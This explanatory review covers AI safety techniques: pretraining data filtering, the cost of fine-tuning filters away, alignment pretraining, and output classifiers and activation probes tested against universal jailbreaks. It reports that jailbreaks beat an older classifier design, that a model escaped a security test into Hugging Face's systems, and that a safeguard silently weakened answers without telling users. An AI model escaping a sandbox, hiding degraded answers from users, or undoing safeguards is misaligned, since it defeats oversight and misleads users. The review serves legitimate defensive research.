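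Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, suggest why retroviruses are easier for these models. Cellular proteins outnumber viral ones about 119 to 1 in the collection used to train them, and most viral proteins are unfamiliar to a model trained on it. ESMC's training data included viruses, but when the model grew from 300 million to 6 billion weights, the share of human-virus proteins it predicted well rose only from about 5 to 17 per cent. For retroviruses, the share rose by roughly 60 points. Many retroviral proteins have relatives in ordinary cells, such as reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, so the training data contains many similar proteins.

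But that can't fully explain the filter's effect. Removing only viral proteins leaves their cellular relatives in the data, and if those were enough, the filtered model would still be good at retroviruses. Presumably the model learns some of what it needs from the relatives and the rest from the viral sequences.

ESM-2 is also weaker on viral proteins than some other protein models. The small effect on influenza may therefore be due more to ESM-2 than to filtering, and filtering could have a larger effect on a model that would otherwise have learned more about influenza. Longer training might also widen the gap, which was still growing when the researchers stopped at less than a third of the steps used for the original ESM-2.

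### What it costs to undo

The researchers then measured how much computation it took to make a filtered model match the unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the figures for the broadest filter on the training task, measured on proteins from bacterial and unclassified viruses. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations, and the prices assume an H100 costs $4 an hour.

| Weights | Computation (exaFLOPs) | Cost |
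|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under 15 cents |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

Matching the unfiltered model on mutations cost about $16 to $23 at the largest model size, the most expensive recovery the researchers measured. They tried only one general approach and think cheaper ones may exist. For comparison, they estimated the cost of one fine-tuning run on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language model at $50.

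Recovery slightly damaged the models' other knowledge. At 650 million weights, the loss on non-viral proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026, which is more than the filter had changed it but less than a tenth of the gap that the training closed on viral proteins. This damage would do little to deter someone who cared only about viruses.

### Why a stronger filter can still be cheap to remove

As in text models, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens with size, because only the unfiltered ones can learn from the viral data. The amount of further training needed to undo the filter depends on how wide that gap is and how fast the filtered model closes it. Larger models improved more with each step of further training, probably because they had already learned more about proteins in general. Maiwald and colleagues had expected this to make recovery quicker, but the wider gap outweighed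 the faster learning, so larger models took longer to recover.

The amount of training needed clearly rose between 150 and 650 million weights, but it may not have risen between 650 million and 3 billion. Each training step takes 4.1 times as much computation at 3 billion weights as at 650 million. Dividing the larger model's range by 4.1 gives 3.4 to 5.9 exaFLOPs, which overlaps with the 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs that the smaller one needed. The larger model's higher total may therefore come entirely from the extra computation per step.

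Larger models also cost more to pretrain. By the rule of thumb for computation, training the largest model took about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations, or around $19,000 at the same prices. Undoing the filter cost at most 0.4 per cent of that. Someone who wants the missing ability would therefore spend far less by starting from the filtered model, which already has the other abilities, than by training a new one.

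Maiwald and colleagues think the cost of undoing the filter could become an obstacle for much larger models. As model size grew 20-fold, from 150 million to 3 billion weights, the cost grew between 30- and 80-fold. If that trend continued up to 40 billion weights, the size of the largest Evo 2, undoing the filter would cost between $900 and $3,600. This estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates far beyond the three sizes tested, with one training run each, and because Evo 2 has a different design and models DNA. But many individuals could afford even the top of that range.

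In the ESM-2 models, the share of pretraining needed for recovery grew with model size, whereas in medical text it shrank. This may be partly because Rathi and Radford trained their larger models on more text, while every ESM-2 model had the same amount of data.

### How proteins differ from text

The researchers could find viral proteins with taxonomic rules and a few manual corrections, without a keyword list or text classifier. This makes filtering easier and more exact, but an organism's name only roughly indicates how dangerous it is. Most viruses don't make people ill, and some toxins come from bacteria or plants, which is one reason to add a list of dangerous organisms, as the developers of ESM3-open did.

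A narrow filter also affected mostly the viral families it removed. A developer could therefore withhold a few families of concern and leave the model useful for research on the others, though text data is rarely so easy to divide.

However, assembling suitable training data, which is the main barrier to undoing a text filter, is much easier for proteins. Most of the relevant data is already public, and people can find it using the same labels that developers use to remove it. Maiwald and colleagues are somewhat encouraged by how much their models relied on data from each viral family, because it suggests that restricting access to sensitive sequences could work. That could help with unpublished sequences, but sequences that people have already copied are much harder to withdraw.

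Biological models also tend to lack the other protections that a chatbot has. A chatbot can learn to refuse harmful requests because requests often reveal what the user wants. An ESM-2 model receives a string of amino acids and returns probabilities, and the same string could come from a vaccine laboratory or from someone who intends harm. A provider can still screen the sequences that users submit. *ESMC 6B*, Biohub's published description of its largest ESMC model, mentions that the organisation's website has safeguards to detect and restrict sequences from controlled pathogens and toxins. Biohub also released the weights after assessing the risks, and people who run the model elsewhere do so without that screening.

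Epoch AI found that, apart from the leading general-purpose language models, only 1.4 per cent of biological models had any safeguards. Of those that did, 35 per cent filtered the training data and 6 per cent filtered inputs or outputs. Among the leading language models with safeguards, 95 per cent filtered inputs or outputs.

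## Filtering toxic text and training against harmful behaviour

A model needs no special knowledge to insult someone or agree to help with a fraud. Researchers tested filtering against these propensities before they tried it on weapons knowledge, where it has worked better. Filtering makes models produce less toxic text, but it can also make them worse at recognising it. In several experiments, models behaved better when researchers kept the bad text and labelled or rewrote it.

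### Labelling bad text instead of removing it

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, made an early direct comparison between filtering and changing the training objective. They trained models with 124 million weights on 3.3 billion tokens and tried to keep the models from generating toxic language, personal details such as phone numbers, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of code. To filter the data, they dropped the documents with the worst average scores and repeated the others to keep the number of tokens the same.

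Conditional training keeps everything. The developer puts a label in front of each sentence, "good" or "bad" depending on its score, and the model learns to predict labels and sentences together:

loss = −Σ log p(label i, sentence i | earlier labels and sentences)

Developers give the trained model the "good" label, and it writes the kind of sentence that followed that label in training. This lets the model learn facts and grammar from an abusive forum thread without imitating the abuse.

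Unlikelihood training also keeps the bad sentences, but trains the model to give their tokens a low probability:

loss = −Σ log p(token) over good sentences − α × Σ log(1 − p(token)) over bad sentences

The number α sets the strength of the second term. If the model gives an insulting word a probability of one half, the word adds 0.69α to the loss. At a probability of 0.01 it adds only 0.01α, so lowering the probability further would barely reduce the loss. The suppression steps in *DETER* don't level off in this way, because the ordinary loss on a removed document can rise without limit.

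Conditional training gave the best balance between reducing unwanted text and preserving ability. The average toxicity score of the model's text was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training, and the model was as good as the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage. Filtering came first or second at reducing unwanted text in all three tasks. For personal details and code, though, it reduced ability more than any other method, as measured by how far the model's predictions were from those of a much larger model (GPT-3 for personal details and Codex, a programming model, for code). Unlikelihood training gave inconsistent results. Models trained this way resisted adversarial prompts best on toxicity and worst on personal details, and the one trained to avoid toxicity did very badly on the last-word test.

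Korbak and colleagues also tried ordinary training followed by conditional training for only the last half or the last tenth of the tokens. For personal details, the score for unwanted text was 0.0013 with conditional training throughout, 0.0018 with it for the last half and 0.0023 with it for the last tenth. A program that searched for adversarial prompts needed ten rounds to draw as much unwanted text from the model trained conditionally throughout as it drew from a fine-tuned model in one. But no method stopped the search from making progress, and the scores were still getting worse when it ended.

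The same scorer labelled the training text and graded the results, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the scorer's biases. The models were also very small, even for 2023.

### What a toxicity filter costs

The crudest filter is a list of banned words. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) reports that filtering with such a list lowered a model's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 68.0 to 62.2 per cent, while a measure of its worst toxicity fell only from 0.93 to 0.88. A better filter used a language model to estimate how likely a set of hateful or inflammatory sentences were to follow each document, and removed the documents that made them likely. With this filter, accuracy fell only to 67.5 per cent and toxicity fell to 0.78.

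Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured the trade-off at several thresholds. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on C4, a public collection of web pages, after scoring each page from 0 to 1 with Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier. The table shows changes relative to the model trained on all the pages.

| Pages removed | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
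|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Score below 0.06 | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output but discarded 39 per cent of the text. Much of that text was probably worth keeping. In another collection, Longpre and colleagues found that books had the most profane and sexual content and were also among the best-written sources. The drop in question-answering performance may simply come from training on less text.

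The loss in recognition is harder to dismiss, because the researchers fine-tuned every model on labelled examples of toxic language before testing it. Most of the drop came from examples that people had designed to be difficult. On the hardest set the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, and on an easier one only from 91.2 to 89.4. The model in the last row, trained without the *least* toxic pages, recognised toxicity best. A developer who builds an output classifier from its own filtered model could therefore end up with a weaker one.

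Even the strictest filter only reduced the rate of toxic continuations from 85 to 55 per cent when the prompt was toxic.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

If filtering makes a model worse at recognising toxicity, it might also make the model harder to correct afterwards. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding toxic text to clean training data.

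Their reasoning starts from how a network stores concepts. It represents each one roughly as a direction in its activations, and because it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions have to overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement(i) = max over j ≠ i of |v(i) · v(j)|

Each v is a direction of length 1, so the value is 0 if the concept is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. In a toy network with four dimensions and 12 patterns to store, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity is rare in the training data, its direction may overlap with that of a harmless concept, and pushing the model away from toxicity will then damage that concept too.

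For the main experiment, they trained models with about a billion weights on some 20 billion tokens of C4, adding text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, as 0 to 25 per cent of the total. They trained two models on each mixture. They then steered the models by shifting some of their activations away from the toxic direction as they generated text. The table compares models trained on clean data with models trained on a mixture containing 10 per cent 4chan text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and the last column gives the loss on ordinary web text.

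| Training data | Steering | Toxicity (ToxiGen) | Toxicity (RealToxicityPrompts) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model is clearly more toxic than the clean one. With weak steering it is clearly less toxic, and its loss barely rises. The advantage is less consistent with stronger steering. The lowest toxicity scores come with a loss of 3.23, which means the model's writing in general is much worse. It is fairer to compare rows with a similar loss, such as medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one. In that comparison, the 4chan model is much less toxic on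 the first set of prompts and slightly more toxic on the second.

The toxic data also helped some kinds of fine-tuning. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the 4chan model scored 27.5 for toxicity on the first set of prompts and the clean model scored 38.9. After ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, they differed by less than two points. With strong steering, an automated jailbreak succeeded on 38.5 per cent of 200 prompts against the 4chan model and 46 per cent against the clean one, a gap small enough that chance could explain part of it.

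Li and colleagues found that steered models were least toxic when around 10 per cent of their training data was 4chan text, and they expect the best share to differ for other models. It may well be lower for large models, which have more dimensions and so can represent concepts with less overlap.

Adding toxic text to the training data helps only if the later steering away from toxicity stays in place. It does when a provider serves the model, because the provider applies the steering. Someone who downloads the weights can leave the steering out, and then has a model more toxic than one trained on clean data.

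### Rewriting harmful pages

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (*Safety Pretraining*, 2025) tried to keep the information in harmful web pages but change how it was presented. They scored pages for harm from 0 (safe) to 5 and used a language model with 8 billion weights to rewrite the harmful ones. In one example, an image-gallery page describing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows. The worst pages became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and the researchers turned those dialogues into short moral lessons. The rewritten pages alone came to over 100 billion tokens.

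Researchers trained models with 1.7 billion weights and gave each the same chat and safety training. At first, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety, and tried the harmful requests again.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered pages | 38.8% |
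| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags added, with a search that avoids them | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the result five points worse. Maini and colleagues think that a model trained without harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. They may be right, but the filter dropped even mildly sensitive pages, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of missing harmful text from the effect of less varied text. Each later row adds to the one before, so the size of each improvement may also depend on the order of the additions. Refusal dialogues train the model directly in the behaviour that the test measures, so it is unsurprising that they worked better than only removing pages.

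The last row uses a version of conditional training. The researchers inserted a warning tag at a random 5 per cent of positions in harmful text. When the finished model writes, a search program keeps several continuations, calculates p(tag | text so far) for each, and discards the half with the highest values. Teaching the model the tag only during fine-tuning worked much less well, and about 30 per cent of harmful requests succeeded. Anyone running the weights can leave out the search, just as they can leave out steering, so the 20.0 per cent in the row above is a better guide to what remains in the model without it.

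The models trained this way did about as well on general tests as those trained on raw web pages. However, they had only 1.7 billion weights, and a model that small can give little dangerous help even when it complies.

### Knowledge and propensity

These results seem to contradict the biology experiment, in which filtering outlasted every other safeguard the researchers tested. To investigate, O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models from *Safety Pretraining*. The filtered models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones, and prompts containing a few examples of the unwanted behaviour also elicited it from them.

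They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge from a small part of the training data, such as scientific facts. It works poorly for propensities like toxicity or complying with harmful requests, which a model can show without knowing any particular fact. Some exposure to bad examples may help with those. They offer this as speculation, but it fits the nerve-agent question well, because a model that is willing to help still can't provide a procedure it never learned.

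The idea also fits some results from other fields. Image generators trained only on safe pictures still produced violent scenes, and models that had lost their medical vocabulary could still learn to refuse medical questions.

It is less clear what the distinction implies for abilities that are neither plain facts nor plain habits.

Insults are the easiest harmful output for a model to produce after filtering, because they use ordinary words and a model that understands what people are proud or ashamed of knows enough to write them. The toxicity filters still made models abusive less often, by half in the strictest case. Filtering therefore affects propensities, but it doesn't make the behaviour difficult to bring back. A lower rate may be enough for a company that mainly wants fewer complaints from ordinary users.

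Hacking requires both precise knowledge and general skill. The details of a particular software flaw often appear in only a handful of documents, and a filter could remove them. But finding a new flaw takes general skill at reading code and reasoning about what it does, which a model learns from millions of harmless programs. Removing that skill would also remove much of the model's programming ability. The chess and Rust experiments suggest that a good general model would also relearn a filtered speciality quickly. Filtering might therefore delay a novice who wants a known attack but do little against a capable model working on an unfamiliar system.

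Persuasion fits the hypothesis worst. It is an ability, so refusal training leaves it in the model, but it is neither precise nor rare. Advertisements, sermons, novels and letters of complaint all teach it. Filtering out manuals on manipulation would barely reduce a model's ability to flatter a reader or play on a fear. The developer has to control when the model uses the ability, through training or checks on its output, and both have to distinguish manipulation from the honest persuasion that a user may want help with.

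It may be more useful to ask whether a model could learn the same ability from the documents the filter keeps than to ask whether the filter targets knowledge or propensity. A model usually couldn't learn a specific laboratory result from those documents, but it could learn to insult or persuade people. Whether it could learn to hack depends on the task and probably on how capable the model is.

### Text about AI and the model's own conduct

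A model's propensity to deceive people or resist being switched off may depend on a fairly narrow set of documents, namely the many stories and articles on the internet about AI systems that do these things. A model trained on them may learn to expect an AI to behave this way, and then do so itself when told that it is an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion weights, using O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model as the baseline.

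A word-based filter removed most discussion of AI from the training data of one new model, cutting about 9 per cent of the pretraining documents. Two others were trained on the unfiltered data plus artificial documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. In one set, AI systems in difficult situations did the right thing, and in the other they did the wrong thing. The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions each. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The figures show how often each model chose the bad action.

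| Training data | Scenarios covered by the artificial documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped with this propensity, which counts against a strict reading of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis. But adding good examples helped far more, and the benefit carried over to scenarios the documents hadn't covered. Tice and colleagues point out that the good examples often describe the AI considering the bad action and rejecting it, whereas the filtered training data contains few examples of an AI facing such a choice.

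Random guessing between two options would score 50 per cent, so the unfiltered model's 45 per cent shows a weak preference for the good action more than a settled tendency to misbehave. On the first set, the result for the model with bad examples is indistinguishable from chance. The evidence that good examples improve a model is much stronger than the evidence that stories about bad AI make one worse.

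The benefit persisted after chat and safety training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the unfiltered model. Oddly, the model with bad examples also behaved better than the unfiltered one after the same training. This resembles the result with 4chan text, where exposure to bad behaviour made it easier to train away.

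Adding the good examples throughout training lowered the average score on seven ability tests from 49 to 45 per cent, with a drop of 11 points on two of them. Removing discussion of AI lowered the average by only one point. Each pretraining run took about 20,000 processor-hours, so the researchers did only one per mixture and can't tell how much of these differences is due to chance.

A model's choice between two written options is also weak evidence of what it would do over a long task with real tools, and models of this size can't carry out such tasks. The good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment either, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general.

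### When to start

Filtering medical text was much less effective when it started late, but examples of AI behaving well could be added near the end of training. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding them in a final stage that made up about 1 per cent of training. After chat and safety training, the model given the examples only in that stage chose the bad action 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for the model that had them throughout. A developer could therefore add the examples to an existing model and revise them without restarting training.

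Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when they added the rewritten pages, refusals and tags from *Safety Pretraining*. They again trained models with 1.7 billion weights and added this material from the start, after 20 per cent of the 600 billion tokens, after 60 per cent, or never. Before adding it, they trained the models only on safe pages.

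With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20 or 60 per cent were the safest before any fine-tuning, and the model trained only on safe pages was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model that started at 20 per cent was the safest. With the search that avoids warning tags, starting at the beginning worked best, presumably because it gave the model the most time to learn what the tag means. Starting early did not reduce ability. Average scores on the general tests ranged from 35.6 to 37.2 per cent, and the model with the earliest start scored highest.

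Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may absorb safety lessons better once it has a grasp of language and the world. Their experiment can't settle this, because starting later also means using less safety material. They note that safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of material, so the amount can't be the whole explanation. But their ranges for attack success come from sampling each model's answers five times, which leaves out variation between training runs. Korbak and colleagues, using models less than a tenth of the size, found that feedback from the start worked best. A developer planning a large model could conclude that safety material belongs somewhere in pretraining, but would have to run its own experiments to find the best starting point.

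## Classifiers around a deployed chatbot

An output classifier is meant to stop a harmful exchange before the user gets much out of it, without changing the chatbot's knowledge or habits. Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of such a system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that needs much less compute. The newer system refuses about one request in 2,000, and in 1,736 hours of testing nobody found a jailbreak that worked on every question.

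Both designs target universal jailbreaks, which get detailed harmful answers to nearly every question in a subject. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice trying to build a weapon would need reliable help with many separate steps and couldn't tell which answers were wrong. A jailbreak that works on one question in ten is much less useful to a novice.

### From written rules to training examples

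Real requests for help with chemical weapons are rare, so Sharma and colleagues generate artificial ones. They start with a constitution, a list in plain language of what the chatbot may and may not discuss. For chemical weapons, the permitted categories include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and the forbidden ones include acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted list is essential for limiting wrongful refusals, and it would cover the farm worker's question about pesticide poisoning.

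A language model that has not been trained to refuse then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples, apply known jailbreaks to them, and have a model write new attacks. They also add harmless requests and answers collected from contractors. They fine-tune language models on the resulting dataset to act as the classifiers.

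A developer who learns of a new danger can quickly update the safeguard by editing the rules and generating new examples. The weakness is that a language model writes these examples, and they may differ from real harmful requests. When Chen and colleagues filtered training data at Anthropic, the classifiers that did best on artificial documents did not produce the best filter for real web pages.

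### Scoring an answer as it appears

The original system has two classifiers. One scores the user's request. The other scores the answer while the chatbot is still writing it, because users expect to see the words as they come. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once that estimate passes a threshold. In simplified form, the training loss is

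loss = −Σ log p(correct label | first t tokens of the answer) + λ × ordinary prediction loss

The sum runs over every position t, and the correct label, "harmful" or "harmless", applies to the whole answer. A single high score ends the answer, and the system can't take back words the user has already seen. Sharma and colleagues found that training on the highest score so far, instead of the score at each token, improved performance.

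#### What the first tests found

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The testers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,700 hours on this (range 3,200 to 7,400). Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives, and nobody got more than six answers at a similar level of detail.

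One report that first looked like a success was the result of a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A developer therefore has to test the surrounding software as well as the classifier.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The researchers then built a version focused on chemical weapons, with fewer false alarms, and ran automated tests on it. With the classifiers, the system refused over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent without them. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the chatbot took 23.7 per cent more computation. These increases were measured on the later version, but the human testing was done on the prototype, so the later version can't be assumed to resist jailbreaks as well as the prototype did.

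### Checking the request and the answer together

Cunningham and colleagues attacked a system of the original design again, with eight questions, and this time testers found universal jailbreaks. Four attacks got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, after an average of 27 hours' work. The classifier scoring the answer never received the request, which was a structural weakness because some answers look harmless until one knows what the user asked.

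The researchers replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This increased compute use by half, because a larger model now had to process every answer. They then reduced compute use by adding a lighter first check. When this check flags an exchange, it only sends it to the stronger classifier, so it can flag a lot of harmless traffic without annoying users.

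#### Probes

In the newest design, the cheap check is a probe, a small formula applied to the chatbot's activations:

score = w · activations + b

The developer fits the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples. A positive score means that the exchange is more likely harmful than harmless. The chatbot has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe on all of them takes

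2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

Probes need some care in training. A single odd word can produce a high score, so the researchers average the score over 16 tokens. Another problem is that the labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose a harmful answer opens with a harmless paragraph on laboratory safety. Ordinary training would push the probe to score that paragraph as half harmful, since the same opening also appears in harmless answers. The researchers therefore weight each position by its score:

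weight at t = exp(score at t) / Σ exp(score at every position)

If we consider only two positions, an opening that scores −2 and a later passage that scores 2, their weights are 0.02 and 0.98. The probe can then score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalizes a confident false alarm. The probe let through more attacks without the averaging and the weighting.

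When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, also scores the exchange. The system then combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25, which is below a threshold of zero, so the answer would go through. Combining them works better than using either alone because they make different mistakes. Combining two separate classifiers helped less because their outputs were more similar.

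#### Comparing the versions

Anthropic ran the new system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal. The table compares the new system with the earlier versions. A high-risk jailbreak is one that got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the usual detail.

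| System | Computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The computation figures are relative to the first row and exclude running the chatbot itself. If the first system adds about 25 per cent to the chatbot's computation, as the system in the 2025 paper did, the newest adds less than 1 per cent.

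The evidence that cost fell is much stronger than the evidence that security improved. At the first system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four high-risk jailbreaks on average, so finding only one could easily be luck. The three newer systems had a combined eight in 993,000 attempts, which is better evidence that scoring the request and the answer together helps. The comparison is still rough, because the systems guarded different models and the tests used different questions and rewards.

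Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. When a bounty programme finds none, the result is best read as a measure of how much work an attack takes.

Getting past the classifiers can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions under two attacks similar to ones that had worked on the older system. Its accuracy fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent under one attack and 49 per cent under the other. A novice who got through this way would get a lot of incorrect chemistry without knowing which parts were wrong, so a classifier's failures may be a little less severe than they appeared in the fairness comparison. But one attack reduced accuracy less than the other, so someone may be able to find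 attacks that reduce it even less.

### Google's probes for cyber misuse

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes similar work at Google DeepMind, which has led to probes in the public versions of Gemini. The probes check for requests for help with cyberattacks. These are harder to identify than requests about nerve agents in one respect, because security teams defending a network ask many of the same questions as attackers.

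They compared probes with language models instructed to look for misuse. The table gives error rates for a simple probe, the probe they selected for further study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier.

| Test | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on legitimate security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
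| Attacks missed in short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks missed in very long requests | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks missed over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks missed when a model had disguised them | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe averages its score over the whole request, so it misses almost everything in long ones. If ten consecutive tokens score 8 and the other 99,990 score −1, the average is still about −1. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, here 8. The researchers trained it only on short requests, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much.

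The choice of threshold depends on which errors the developer considers worse. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary requests a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on security questions a weight of 2. A developer with these weights would accept missing ten more attacks in a hundred to avoid wrongly flagging one more ordinary request in a hundred. This trade can be reasonable because ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks.

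On the weighted average of all the tests, the selected probe had a slightly higher error than Flash (2.6 per cent against 2.0) at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using the probe for clear cases and Flash for doubtful ones gave a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error overlap. The researchers acknowledge that none of these methods did much against attackers who adapt to the defence.

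### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which ten are harmful. A classifier catches 95 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. On average it flags

0.95 × 10 = 9.5 harmful requests

0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000 harmless requests

so the share of flags that are correct is

9.5 / (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9 per cent.

More than 99 in 100 flags are mistakes, even though the classifier makes few errors of either kind. Halving the false-alarm rate to 0.05 per cent would raise the share of correct flags only to about 1.9 per cent. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless request in 100,000. The share of correct flags depends just as much on how common misuse is. If 1,000 of the million requests were harmful, nearly half of the flags would be correct with the same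 classifier.

A single flag is therefore enough reason to withhold one answer, which only slightly inconveniences a harmless user, but it is a very poor reason to close an account. A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first's. Suppose it keeps the flag on 95 per cent of the harmful requests and only 1 per cent of the harmless ones. About nine harmful and ten harmless requests would remain, few enough for a person to review. In practice the mistakes overlap, because if one classifier wrongly flags a virologist's question, the next probably will too.

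### Blocking the answer or switching models

Anthropic has added an alternative to blocking an answer. When the classifiers in Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, can answer it instead. The farm worker would then get a decent explanation of pesticide poisoning. According to Anthropic's help pages, users can turn this off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation so that they can edit the request or choose another model.

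Anthropic said at the launch that it had set the safeguards cautiously and that more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no switch. That leaves room for far more interruptions than the 0.05 per cent of traffic in the earlier test. Fable's classifiers also cover more subjects, including cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model's abilities. But part of the difference may come from counting sessions, which contain many requests. If each request has a 0.05 per cent chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in a session of 100 requests is

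1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 per cent.

For an AI agent that takes 1,000 steps to finish a job, with a check at each step, the chance of at least one false alarm is 39 per cent. A false alarm is also more disruptive there, because it can halt hours of work. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI warned, before releasing its Astra model, that its safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. In ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, users may get a chance to review the flagged action, but for customers who connect through the programming interface, the task stops.

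OpenAI uses the same checks to detect harmful actions that the model takes unprompted. In July 2026, one of its models broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test. Fried quotes the company as saying that, based on later testing, those safeguards would have prevented the incident.

#### Telling the user

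Fable 5 originally had another safeguard that users couldn't see. For requests about building the most advanced language models, it would make Claude less effective without notifying the user or switching models. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, drew attention to this in Anthropic's documentation. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" (Willison, 2026) and told Fortune (2026) that these requests, too, would visibly switch to Opus 4.8.

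A hidden safeguard makes it harder for an attacker to learn what triggers it. But a harmless user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model is bad at the subject or the safeguard has limited its answer, so nobody reports the false alarms and the developer loses the easiest way to find them. Filtering training data has the same drawback.

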